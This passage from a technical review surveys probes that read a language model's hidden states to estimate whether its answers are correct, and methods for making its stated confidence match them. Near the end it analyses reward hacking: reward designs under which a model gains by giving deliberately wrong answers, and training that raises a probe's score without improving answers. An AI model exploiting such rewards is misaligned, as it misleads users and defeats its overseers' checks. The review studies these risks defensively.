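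Interventions on the hidden states can test whether the model uses the information, and Kazei tried them for refusal and for correctness. A strong push along the refusal direction made Qwen3-1.7B begin 97% of its previously wrong answers with refusal wording, but only 30% ended as refusals. Pushing either way along the correctness direction had similar effects, changing few answers and showing no sign of adding knowledge. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* also reports that steering with its probes' directions did not improve the model's answers. These failures do not prove that the models ignore the information. A head's direction may predict correctness without being the one the model uses, and a push cannot supply a fact the model lacks. The best evidence that a model uses the information is still the work on Gemma 3 27B, in which shifting the model's internal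 confidence changed how often it abstained, and that result does not depend on how well calibrated any head is.

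## How heads perform on new tasks and against cheaper signals

A head can be useful whether or not it shows self-knowledge, but its estimates have to stay accurate on questions unlike those in its training set. They also have to be worth the work of collecting hidden states and graded answers, since an operator can instead sample several answers or ask the model to state its confidence.

### When the share of right answers changes

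A head's score depends on what the hidden state indicates about an answer and on how often the training answers were right. Let $\pi$ be the share of right answers in training. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer with hidden state $h$ is right are

$$\frac{P(y=1\mid h)}{P(y=0\mid h)}=\frac{P(h\mid y=1)}{P(h\mid y=0)}\times\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

Now suppose the share of right answers on a new task is $\pi'$. If right answers produce the same distribution of hidden states on both tasks, and wrong answers do too, only the last factor changes. Writing $\text{logit}(p)$ for the log-odds $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, the corrected probability $p'$ follows from

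$$\text{logit}(p')=\text{logit}(p)+\text{logit}(\pi')-\text{logit}(\pi)$$

The correction adds the same constant to the log-odds of every answer. Without the correction, the head ranks answers as well as before, but its scores are all too low or all too high. If 73% of answers were right in training and 94.4% are right on the new task, the constant is the difference in log-odds, 2.82 − 0.99 = 1.83, and a score of 0.50 becomes 0.86.

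The assumption about hidden states often fails. For example, a head might correctly give 0.9 to questions about famous people and 0.1 to questions about obscure ones. A new set with more questions about obscure people lowers the model's accuracy, but both scores are still right, and the correction would make them too low. A change in accuracy alone therefore doesn't justify the correction. A safer approach is to grade about a hundred answers from the new task and compare their accuracy with the head's average score on them. If the two differ, the builder can fit the constant to those grades, which amounts to Platt scaling with the slope fixed at 1.

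### Early transfer tests

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tested two versions of their P(IK) head on tasks far from the head's training questions. They trained one on TriviaQA alone and the other on TriviaQA, arithmetic, Python functions and LAMBADA, a story-completion task. Neither was trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Task | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier, trivia only | Brier, four tasks |
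|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

Arithmetic shows most clearly that a head can rank problems well but give poorly calibrated probabilities. The head trained only on trivia ranked the arithmetic problems well, but its Brier score was more than four times that of the head whose training included arithmetic. On LAMBADA, the trivia-trained head also ranked poorly. It gave low scores almost everywhere, and its Brier score was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always predicting 0.5.

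Training on more tasks improved every score in the table, but it didn't ensure calibration on a task the head hadn't been trained on. On GSM8K, the head trained on trivia was mostly underconfident, and the head trained on four tasks was overconfident.

The head handled new context better than new tasks. Its estimate on the rodeo question rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included a relevant article. Across TriviaQA, adding the relevant Wikipedia article also raised the average estimate, and shorter articles raised it more. On GSM8K, the estimate generally rose as the prompt included more of a correct hint. Hints from failed solutions produced lower estimates than good hints but still partly misled the head, and hints from unrelated problems lowered the estimate.

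### Trivia heads on other questions

Xi and colleagues tested transfer with a linear probe that had trained only on TriviaQA, and they did not recalibrate it for the other question sets. If accuracy were the only thing that changed, we could predict the resulting error. A calibrated head with Brier score $B$ gives right answers an average score that is higher than that of wrong answers by $1-\frac{B}{\pi(1-\pi)}$. When the share of right answers moves from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, the average score moves by only that fraction of the change, which leaves a gap between average score and accuracy of

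$$\frac{B}{\pi(1-\pi)}\,\left|\pi'-\pi\right|$$

ECE cannot be smaller than this gap. For Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA, $B$ was 0.081 and $\pi$ was 0.729, so the gap should be 0.41 times the change in accuracy. The last column of the table gives this prediction.

| Questions | Accuracy | ECE, head | ECE, stated confidence | Lowest ECE expected from the change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.729 | 0.015 | 0.178 | 0 |
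| EntityQuestions | 0.267 | 0.014 | 0.529 | 0.19 |
| NQ-open | 0.440 | 0.078 | 0.436 | 0.12 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 0.066 | 0.075 | 0.661 | 0.27 |
| MATH-500 | 0.944 | 0.398 | 0.045 | 0.09 |

On all three new factual sets, the head did better than predicted. Its scores fell along with the model's accuracy, presumably because the hidden states already reflected that the model knew fewer of the answers. The base-rate correction would have hurt calibration here. On EntityQuestions, it would have lowered a score of 0.50 to 0.12, although the uncorrected scores had an ECE of only 0.014. Results for Ministral-3-8B were similar, with ECEs of 0.023 on TriviaQA, 0.043 on EntityQuestions and 0.106 on NQ-open, compared with 0.247, 0.627 and 0.513 for the model's stated confidence.

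Ranking degraded more than calibration on these sets. The Qwen head's AUROC was 0.948 on TriviaQA, 0.913 on EntityQuestions, 0.826 on NQ-open and 0.705 on SimpleQA-Verified. The ECE of 0.075 on SimpleQA-Verified is less impressive than it looks, because it is larger than the model's accuracy there.

On the mathematics problems of MATH-500, by contrast, the head's probabilities were far too low, though it still ranked answers well, with an AUROC of 0.864 against 0.638 for stated confidence. Stated confidence had a low ECE only because the model was nearly always right and nearly always claimed to be sure. Both sets of figures cover only the 70% of responses from which the researchers could read a confidence number.

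Xi and colleagues attribute the head's poor calibration on mathematics to the difference in accuracy between the trivia and mathematics sets, but that can explain only part of it. Since 5.6% of the mathematics answers were wrong, an ECE of 0.398 means that the average score was between 0.55 and 0.66. If only accuracy had changed, the average should have risen from 0.73 on trivia to about 0.86. But the head scored solved mathematics problems lower than trivia answers, so the hidden states must also differ between the two tasks. The correction would still help, since it turns a score of 0.60 into 0.90, but a constant fitted to graded mathematics answers would be more reliable.

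Calibration heads transfer between factual datasets better than simpler signals do. Xi and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression to the response's length, stated confidence, number of hesitations and token probabilities. The regression's ECE on TriviaQA was 0.042, not much worse than the head's. On the other three factual datasets, its average ECE was 0.332, compared with 0.056 for the head. Forecasting heads can also transfer to new sources. Sarfati and colleagues found that their head stayed better calibrated than stated probabilities on two news sources outside its training data. Its ECE was 0.064 on questions from one source, Sky Sports, compared with 0.044 on the original test set.

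### After both sides are rescaled

Comparing a head with raw stated confidence favors the head, because only the head was trained on graded answers. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, which studies when to trust a model and when to trust people on tasks such as spotting deceptive messages or unsafe plans. For Qwen3.5-9B, they compared two probes, which read the middle layer at the last token of the answer, with four scores based on the model's output, and they applied Platt scaling to both kinds of signal.

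| Signal | ECE, raw | ECE, rescaled | Brier, raw | Brier, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.141 | 0.072 | 0.198 | 0.184 |
| Neural-network probe | 0.125 | 0.039 | 0.202 | 0.196 |
| Stated confidence | 0.221 | 0.020 | 0.235 | 0.198 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.130 | 0.037 | 0.222 | 0.197 |
| Entropy of sampled answers | 0.629 | 0.025 | 0.663 | 0.189 |
| "Computed confidence" | 0.250 | 0.016 | 0.255 | 0.187 |

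Before rescaling, the linear probe's Brier score was 0.024 better than the best output-based signal's. After rescaling, its lead was 0.003, too small to matter in practice, and every output-based signal had a lower ECE than the probe. Entropy's scores before rescaling mean little, because entropy is not a probability and is high when the model is unsure.

On TriviaQA, by contrast, the head kept a large lead over rescaled stated confidence. The difference may be partly due to the tasks, because a trivia answer is a fact that the model either has or lacks, whereas a judgment about deception or safety may not leave such a clear trace in the model's internal features. The probes also had to work across several very different datasets at once.

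The low rescaled ECEs may understate the error on a single task because they pool those datasets. If a score is 15 points too high on one task and 15 points too low on another, the errors can cancel within a bin. Shi and colleagues measured this effect for the output-based signals of commercial models. Rescaling lowered the pooled ECE to between 0.04 and 0.09, but the ECE within single datasets stayed between 0.14 and 0.18. An operator who runs only one kind of task would face the larger error.

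Shi and colleagues also trained a head with LoRA, the low-rank method that Kapoor and colleagues had found to transfer better than frozen features. They trained it on only 348 answers, and its input was the question, the reasoning and the answer. They calculated AUROC within each dataset and averaged the results, so the head could not score higher by recognising which dataset a question came from. The head reached 0.728, against 0.698 for agreement among five samples. The interval for the difference ran from −0.031 to 0.091, so neither was clearly better overall, but on safety tasks the head led by 0.114, with an interval from 0.028 to 0.201. The head needed a fifth of the computation that sampling did, but its score dropped by 0.140 when the reasoning was removed from its input.

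Better confidence estimates did not reliably lead to better decisions. In one test, a simple rule chose between the model's answer and a human committee's by comparing their confidence. With the linear probe's scores, the chosen answers outperformed both the model's and the committee's on two of the seven datasets where probe scores were available, and the larger gain was 2.2 percentage points. To improve on both, the rule has to identify questions that people get right and the model gets wrong. A good estimate of the model's accuracy helps identify the questions the model gets wrong, but not which of them people get right.

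### Mistakes that the model repeats

A head should be most valuable on questions where the model gives the same wrong answer every time, because sampling fails there. Xi and colleagues looked for such cases by asking Qwen3-14B 1,502 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, each with the options in four different orders. They fitted a new head to graded MMLU answers for this test. The table groups the questions by whether the model's usual answer changed with the order of the options.

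| Usual answer | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in every order | 0.987 | 0.938 | 0.909 |
| Changes with the order | 0.420 | 0.848 | 0.573 |
| The same wrong option in every order | 0.044 | 0.889 | 0.674 |

The head gave the repeated mistakes an average score of 0.67, higher than the 0.57 it gave to unstable answers that were right ten times as often. Its scores depended more on how stable the answer was than on whether it was right. More grading would probably not fix this, because the training grades already marked such answers as wrong. On training questions that the model never got right, the average score was 0.71, even though each score came from a head that had not been trained on that question. A linear head apparently does not distinguish well between firm misconceptions and firm knowledge.

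The overall ECE on these questions was still only 0.030 because repeated mistakes were a small part of the test. An operator who assumes this figure applies to each kind of answer will trust the misconceptions too much.

Mathematics heads have a similar weakness. The head that Subhnil and colleagues trained gave scores of at least 0.5 to 81% of the 8-billion-parameter model's solutions that a single step had ruined, and to nearly the same share of its failures on problems it could almost never solve. It gave such scores to only 47% of the failures that another attempt could have fixed, so it did best on errors that an operator could also have dealt with by sampling again. This weakness depends partly on training. A second head, which read the same hidden states but learned from how often the model succeeded when it continued from each step, scored the unrecoverable failures lower than the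 recoverable ones. The two heads also differed in design, so the change of training target may not be the only cause.

Some evidence suggests that a head can detect repeated errors. Shi and colleagues tested one on SHADE-Arena, where the model judges whether an AI agent's actions are suspicious. The model gave five identical answers to 62% of the items. Agreement among samples had an AUROC of only 0.560, compared with 0.665 for the LoRA head. But the head missed most of what was predictable, since a reference score based on whether the model's other answers to the same item were right reached 0.900.

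### Cost and access

A trained head takes almost no compute to run, and Yang and colleagues judge that linear probes offer a good balance between compute and the quality of the estimate. Measuring agreement among ten samples requires nine extra answers per question. If a builder generates 10,000 answers to train a head, the head has used less generation than ten-fold sampling after about 1,100 questions. With 348 training answers and a comparison with five samples, the two methods break even at 87 questions. These figures leave out grading, which can easily take more resources than generation, but output-based signals also need some graded answers before their values can serve as probabilities.

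The choice of method usually depends on access. A head requires hidden states, so it suits operators who run an open-weight model themselves, or a provider that adds a head to its own service. Someone who receives only text has to use stated confidence or repeated sampling. The results from Shi and colleagues suggest that this may sacrifice little accuracy on a single kind of task with enough graded answers for Platt scaling. Hidden states help much more on varied factual questions, where a map fitted to stated confidence on one set fails on the next.

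There is little evidence for the systems many people now use. Xi and colleagues tested models of up to 14 billion parameters, and Shi and colleagues fitted their heads to one of 9 billion. The 2022 study used a 52-billion-parameter model and Xiao and colleagues used 70-billion-parameter models, but in both cases the researchers fine-tuned the predictor instead of reading a frozen model. Sarfati and colleagues' probe on GLM-4.5-Air is the closest to a large-scale test, though that model runs only a small part of its network for each token. None of these studies shows whether a head trained on a frozen model transfers better or worse between tasks as the model grows.

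Long answers are harder to study. Xi and colleagues left them out, noting that a head needs stable grades and long texts rarely have a single right-or-wrong label. Tool calls are easier to grade, and Subramani and colleagues' heads helped much more with them than with summaries. However, the researchers graded the calls one at a time, so it is unclear how accurate a head's estimates would be when an agent makes a long series of calls and an early mistake affects everything after it.

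## Bringing the head's estimate into what the model says

Chat users see a model's text, not its hidden states. Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, made an early attempt to get a head's estimate into that text. Their chatbot, a 2.7-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot, answered only 4.8% of trivia questions correctly but sounded confident in 29% of its answers. They trained the head, a small network, on 50,000 graded answers to estimate from the chatbot's hidden states whether an answer was right. They also fine-tuned the chatbot to reword an answer in a confident or hesitant tone, depending on a control token in its input. The system requested a confident tone when the head's score was above 0.375 and a hesitant tone otherwise.

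The share of confident answers that were right rose from 13.7% to 38.9%, and overall accuracy did not change significantly. But confident answers fell from 1,062 to 72 out of 3,793, and the correct ones among them fell from about 145 to 28. The chatbot's confident tone became more informative mainly because the chatbot used it much less often. With only two tones, a reader also can't tell whether the head's score was 0.4 or 0.9.

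Rewording can change the answer as well as the tone. When asked what kind of animal a frogmouth (a bird) is, the original chatbot described a freshwater reptile, and the reworded version guessed a freshwater fish. Mielke and colleagues reduced this problem by adding a second token to make the chatbot keep its answer. With that token, 88% of the original's correct answers stayed correct when the chatbot reworded them confidently, compared with 57% without it. The hidden states added little to the prediction of correctness, since a separate text classifier with no access to them did almost as well.

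A builder now has four main options.

| Option | What changes | Hidden states needed in use? |
|---|---|---|
| Show the head's number beside the answer | Nothing in the model | Yes |
| Steer the model as it states its confidence | The model's calculations, for that response only | Yes |
| Retrain the model to state the head's number | The model's weights | No |
| Train stated confidence on outcomes, without a head | The model's weights | No |

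The simplest option is to show the reader the head's number alongside the model's answer. The model's answers stay the same, and the builder can refit or replace the head at any time. However, the text may contradict the number. In the York example, a reader would see the model's 85% next to the head's 0.665 and have to decide which to trust. Software could delete the 85%, but the surrounding text would sound as confident as before. The model also can't use the head's number later in the conversation unless the software adds it to the prompt.

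### Steering stated confidence

Miao and Ungar steered stated confidence by adding a vector to the hidden states, as in the abstention experiment on Gemma. To find the vector, they asked for ratings of the same questions under 11 instructions that called for different levels of confidence. For each question, they subtracted the average hidden state for ratings below 0.25 from the average for ratings above 0.75. They then averaged these differences over the questions. Comparing ratings of the same question keeps its difficulty out of the vector. With $v$ for the vector, rescaled to the typical length of a hidden state, the steered hidden state is

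$$h'=h+\alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ raises stated confidence and a negative one lowers it. No single value would suit every question, so the method sets $\alpha$ in two stages:

1. A probe reads the hidden state at the end of a prompt that asks only for a solution, and estimates the success rate $\hat p$.
2. In a separate pass, the model rates its confidence without solving the problem, while the software steers it with $\alpha=f^{-1}(\hat p)$. Here $f(\alpha)$ is the average confidence that the model stated at strength $\alpha$ on validation questions.

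Steering in the separate pass does not change the solution, so it avoids the loss of accuracy that came with steering under the joint prompt. The table shows ECE on mathematics problems and, for comparison, includes SteerConf, a method that combines ratings from cautious and confident prompts.

| Model | Unsteered | SteerConf | Two-stage steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.463 | 0.037 |
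| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.243 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.195 | 0.107 |

These figures use the average of 50 steered ratings per question, so a single rating would be noisier. Steering also changes confidence only within a limited range in some models. On trivia questions, changing $\alpha$ from −0.75 to 0.75 raised Llama's average confidence from 18% to 88%, but Qwen's only from 46% to 68%. If a head assigns an answer a confidence of 0.1, Qwen may need much stronger steering to output a value that low.

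Even when steering works perfectly, the model only states the probe's estimate $\hat p$, which the software already had before steering. The comparison leaves out the probe's own ECE, so it doesn't show how much calibration is lost between the probe's estimate and the stated number.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence*, intervene only when a probe suspects a confident mistake. Their models solve a mathematics problem and then fill in a field with "yes" or "no" to indicate whether they are confident. Qwen3-4B wrote "yes" for 97.5% of the problems. The probe reads a token in the fixed text between the answer and this field, and estimates the probability $s$ that a confident answer is wrong. If $s$ is at least 0.5, the software rescales the outputs of attention heads in the next four layers. (Attention heads are the parts of a layer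 that bring in information from earlier tokens, and have nothing to do with calibration heads.) The output $z$ of each attention head becomes

$$z'=\left(1+(g-1)s\right)z$$

where $g$ is a constant that Li and colleagues fitted for that attention head. A constant of 1 leaves the output alone, and the training penalised other values. The answer is already complete at this point, so the intervention cannot change it.

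Intervening at the last token before the field changed 82.2% of Qwen's wrong "yes" responses to "no", but also 10.8% of its right ones. ECE fell from 0.219 to 0.117, and AUROC rose from 0.665 to 0.903. Intervening at the five tokens before that gave a lower ECE (0.092) and changed fewer right responses (5.1%), but it also corrected fewer wrong ones (63.3%). The intervention worked less well on Gemma 3 4B, where it corrected 52.5% of wrong responses, changed 11.6% of right ones, and gave a final ECE of 0.169.

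These percentages have different bases. Suppose 780 of 1,000 confident answers are right, roughly as Qwen's original ECE implies. Intervening at the last token would mark 181 wrong answers and 84 right ones "no", and 95% of the remaining "yes" answers would be right. Intervening at the other five tokens would mark 139 wrong answers and 40 right ones "no", and 90% of the remaining "yes" answers would be right. The better setting depends on whether a missed error is worse than a needless check.

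Li and colleagues show that a fixed steering vector at the same layer corrected almost nothing. They don't compare their method with software that writes "no" whenever the probe's score reaches 0.5, which would be easy to build because their system already forces the text around the field. A builder who can read and change hidden states can also print the probe's number, so steering is useful only if it does something more, such as making the text agree with the number. Ji, Yu and colleagues, in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, found that a single linear feature governs how uncertain a model's wording sounds, so a head might be able to steer tone as well as numbers.

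### Retraining the model to state the head's number

Neither showing the number nor steering works for someone who receives only text from another company's model. A developer can solve this by using the head during training and then removing it. *Learning to Generate Verbalized Confidences* describes an early version of this idea, which used held-out data to map uncertainty estimates to probabilities and then fine-tuned a small model on examples that stated those probabilities.

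Xi and colleagues did this with reasoning models and a linear probe, in five steps:

1. **Sample.** The reasoning model writes 20 responses to each TriviaQA training question. The temperature is 1.5, compared with 0.6 in testing, to make the responses more varied.
2. **Score.** The probe reads the hidden state just before each answer and outputs a probability of being right.
3. **Overwrite.** Software replaces every confidence number in the response with the probe's score. In the York response, 85 becomes 66 both in the reasoning and after the answer, and York stays.
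4. **Filter.** Another model, Gemma-4-31B, checks whether the tone still fits the new number, since "definitely" next to 35 would teach the student to contradict itself. For each question, the first response with a top rating enters the training set, starting with those whose scores are closest to the question's average.
5. **Fine-tune.** The base version of the same model trains on 10,000 of these responses. For Qwen3-14B, the tokens of the final confidence number count more in the loss than other tokens do.

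The finished student states a calibrated number without a head. Xi and colleagues trained other students in the same way but with different targets. The table gives the results for Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA, along with averages over three other sets of factual questions.

| Target for stated confidence | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets | Brier, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.715 | 0.468 |
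| Success rate | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.747 | 0.220 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.063 | 0.236 | 0.753 | 0.222 |
| Head's score for the answer | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 | 0.147 |
| Head's average score for the question | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.785 | 0.141 |

Training on the head's average score for each question lowered ECE a little more than training on its scores for single answers. Averaging removes the differences between answers to the same question, which this head estimates poorly. With Ministral-3-8B, ECE on the other sets fell from 0.634 to 0.140 with single-answer scores and to 0.089 with averages.

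The student is still less reliable than the head whose scores it was trained on. On the same three sets, the head had an average ECE of 0.056 and an AUROC of 0.815 on the original model's answers, compared with 0.113 and 0.783 for the student. Part of the head's advantage is therefore lost when the model has to state the estimate in text. Like the head, the student also misses mistakes that the model repeats.

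Accuracy on the other sets rose slightly, from 25.8% to 27.9%. The improvement came from starting with the base model, since a student that started from the reasoning model stayed at 25.8%. Xi and colleagues found that the right answer appeared more often in the reasoning of students that started from the base model.

### Why the less accurate label taught better

On other question sets, the student trained on the success rate had twice the ECE of the student trained on the head's estimate, even though the success rate was closer than the head's estimate to the model's accuracy on fresh samples of the training questions.

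The two labels differ both in how they rank the training examples and in the values they assign. To separate these effects, Xi and colleagues made two hybrid labels. For each, they ranked the examples by one label and assigned the other label's values in that order, from highest to lowest.

Assigning the head's values in the order of the success rates halved ECE on TriviaQA, from 0.096 to 0.047. It barely changed ECE on the other sets, which was 0.233, compared with 0.228 for the ordinary success-rate label in this comparison. Assigning the success rates' values in the head's order lowered ECE on the other sets to 0.145. The order therefore accounts for about 70% of the head's advantage on new question sets, while the values mainly help on questions like those used in training.

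Xi and colleagues suggest that the head's order is easier to learn. Let $t$ be a question's success rate and $h$ the model's hidden state:

$$t=m(h)+\varepsilon$$

Here $m(h)$ is the part predictable from the hidden state $h$, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. A student can learn $m(h)$ as a general rule, but it can reproduce $\varepsilon$ only by memorising individual questions, which doesn't help with new ones. The head's score is calculated from $h$, so it contains no $\varepsilon$. Label noise averages out in a linear head, but a student with 14 billion parameters and 10,000 examples has ample capacity to memorise it.

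Several findings support this account. Students fitted labels in the head's order more closely during training. Questions that the models almost never got right accounted for 92% of the gap in Brier score between the success-rate student and the student with the head's order. Noise from having few samples would be worst on questions that the model gets right about half the time, so it does not seem to be the cause. Question averages also performed better, which shows that the head's advantage does not depend on labelling each answer separately.

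On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the success rate was again a more accurate label than the head's estimate, with a typical error of 0.066 against 0.255. The student trained on the head's estimates still had a lower ECE than the student trained on success rates, 0.023 against 0.109. When Xi and colleagues shuffled the answer options, the stated confidence of the student trained on the head's estimates changed about half as much as the other student's.

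Even so, the hybrids show that the order matters but not why. A more direct test would add random noise to the head's scores until they fitted the training questions as badly as $m(h)$ fits the success rates. If a student trained on these noisy scores did as badly as the success-rate student, that would favour the memorisation explanation.

### A preregistered failure and its rescue

A smaller experiment on success rates failed for a simpler reason. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Jon-Paul Cacioli preregistered a protocol and fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B on trivia questions. The model answered each question ten times, and the number of right answers set the confidence target, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Cacioli calls this signal self-consistency, but it is a success rate, because it measures how often the samples match a reference answer rather than how often they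 agree with each other.

The protocol kept only questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid training the model on wrong answers. This left 1,107 of 2,000 questions, nearly all with confidence targets close to 95%. The model learned to state 95% whatever the question. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. These results met the preregistered condition for stopping the project.

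Cacioli then removed the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions, and AUROC rose to 0.774. A control with the same targets in random order reached only 0.501, so the gain came from matching targets to questions, not from learning a format. Cacioli did not preregister this second attempt, which used one model and one training run.

The retrained model gave nearly every answer a confidence of either 5% or 95%. About 22% of the answers at 5% were right, as were 77% of those at 95%, which implies an ECE of about 0.18. Accuracy was 49.7%, about as low as in the first attempt, so the wrong answers in the new training data probably did not cause the drop. A linear probe on the original model's last layer had an AUROC of 0.805. It would have ranked answers better than the retrained model did, without reducing accuracy.

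A follow-up, *Making LLMs Say What They Know*, uses a probe's scores as targets instead, in eight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Its abstract reports that stated confidence recovered 91–115% of the probe's discrimination in models of up to 32 billion parameters. At 70 billion, the method closed 66% of the gap. That result was measured from the probabilities of the confidence tokens, not the number in the text, so someone who sees only the text may not get the full benefit in the largest models.

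### Training stated confidence on outcomes

A developer can also leave out the head and train the stated number directly on whether answers were right. *ConfTuner* (2025) does this with a version of the Brier score for confidence tokens. If $\pi_k$ is the probability that the model will state a confidence of $k$ percent, and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is

$$L=\sum_{k}\pi_k\left(\frac{k}{100}-y\right)^2$$

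As with the ordinary Brier score, the expected loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to $p$, the true chance that the answer is right. Training therefore needs only a grade for each answer, not an estimate of $p$.

Xi and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with this loss on the same kind of trivia questions. On the other three sets, the trained model had an AUROC of 0.815, equal to the head's own average, and a Brier score of 0.136. Both were better than those of any student trained on the head's scores. Its ECE of 0.125 was slightly worse than those students' 0.099 and 0.113. The differences in Brier score and ECE are small and come from a single ConfTuner run.

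ConfTuner's bigger weakness in this comparison was inconsistency. Its loss covers only the final confidence, but about 22% of responses also state one in the reasoning. In 28% of those, the two numbers differed by more than 20 points, compared with 0.1% for the student trained on the head's scores. A reader who sees the reasoning would notice the contradiction, but for a system that uses only the final number, outcome training looks about as good and saves the developer from building a head.

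Reinforcement learning can train the answer and the stated number together. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If the model states confidence $q$, its reward is

$$R=y-(q-y)^2$$

A right answer with full confidence earns 1, a wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, and a wrong answer with full confidence earns −1. If an answer is right with probability $p$, the best statement is $q=p$, and the expected reward is then

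$$p-p(1-p)=p^2$$

This rises with $p$, so the model always gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A logarithmic penalty would not have this property, because, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, a model could avoid the penalty by giving wrong answers with almost no confidence. A deliberate error stated with zero confidence scores 0, while an answer with an even chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, scores $0.5-0.69=-0.19$ on average. An answer stated with honest confidence scores higher than the deliberate error only if $p$ is above about 0.65.

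According to the guide, the Brier penalty is safe because it is bounded. But its weight matters too. If the penalty is doubled, the expected reward becomes $p(2p-1)$, which is negative for every $p$ between 0 and 0.5. The model would then do better to give a deliberately wrong answer to any question it would probably get wrong.

Damani and colleagues report that RLCR substantially improved calibration while keeping accuracy high, on tasks like those used in training and on others, and that it did better than classifiers trained afterwards to assign confidence. Wang and colleagues got much worse results when they used RLCR as a baseline for their own method. Its average accuracy on mathematics was 61.0%, compared with 62.1% for ordinary reinforcement learning. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, its ECE was 0.562, compared with 0.110 for a head trained alongside ordinary reinforcement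 learning. Its stated confidence also clustered on a few values, which made it less useful for deciding when to stop reasoning.

The two studies used different models and data, and researchers often tune a competing method less carefully than their own. Wang and colleagues gave every method the same training settings, which may not have suited RLCR. Their result isn't enough to conclude that stated confidence can't match a head.

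### What training on the head takes away

Before a developer trains the model to state the head's number, the head's estimate and the model's stated confidence are partly separate, so a disagreement between them is informative. In the York example, the gap between the model's 85 and the head's 66 could alert an operator to check the answer. After training, both would be 66, and the operator would lose that warning even though the answer would still be wrong.

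Suppose the head and the model's stated confidence each give high scores to 30% of wrong answers. If their mistakes are unrelated, both scores are high for only 9% of wrong answers, so accepting an answer only when both are high is a useful safeguard. Once the model has learned to copy the head, both are high for 30%, and the second score adds no protection. In practice, copying removes less protection than this, because the two scores already share some mistakes, such as high confidence in firm misconceptions. Training stated confidence on whether answers were correct keeps the two scores more independent, because it doesn't use the head's scores. But if the same grader labels the data for both, they will still share its errors.

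Retraining the model can also invalidate the head. The weights $w$ of a linear probe are fitted to one model's hidden states, and fine-tuning may change them even where the answers stay the same. Xi and colleagues' student models start from a different checkpoint, so the original head has never been fitted to their hidden states. Xi and colleagues chose the probe's settings again even for a higher sampling temperature, and the best layer for Ministral changed from 20 to 24.

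Using the head's score as part of a reward is riskier. A linear head's log-odds are $w\cdot h+b$, so any change $\Delta h$ in the hidden state that makes $w\cdot\Delta h$ positive raises the score, whether or not the answer improves. Reinforcement learning changes both the text and the hidden states, and it will favour such changes if they increase the reward. Xi and colleagues largely avoid this problem by keeping the head fixed, scoring the responses before training starts, and never rewarding the student for a high score.

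Wang and colleagues' experiments show that including a head's score in the reward can lower accuracy or worsen the head's calibration. One variant added the head's score to the reward whenever the final answer was right. Its accuracy on AIME 2025 problems was 32.8%, against 37.3% without this addition. Another variant subtracted a Brier penalty on the head's score for the final answer. Accuracy stayed about the same, but the head's ECE rose from 0.195 to 0.317, and all of the error was overconfidence. These problems occurred even though the head was refitted throughout training in both variants. The results don't prove that the model learned to exploit the head, but they show that using even a proper scoring rule in the reward this way can make the head worse.

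After any such training, the developer needs to grade the retrained model's answers to new questions that weren't used to fit the head, filter the responses or fine-tune the model. Some of these questions should come from a different kind of task. The model's stated confidence has to match how often these answers are correct, not the head's scores. For answers stated at 70% confidence, estimating accuracy with a 95% confidence interval of ±5 percentage points takes about 320 answers, each to a different question.

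The developer should then fit a new head to the retrained model's hidden states, using half of the new questions, and compare the scores from the old head, the new head and the stated confidence on the other half. If the old head does clearly worse than the new one, the hidden states have probably shifted. If the new head ranks answers better than the stated confidence does, the hidden states still contain information that the stated confidence doesn't reflect.

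When a head is part of the reward, a second head that is kept out of the reward and regularly refit on graded answers can serve as a check. A rise in the rewarded head's average score without a matching rise in accuracy is a warning sign. The second head may share the first one's weaknesses because both use the same hidden states, so only graded outcomes can show whether the model has improved.
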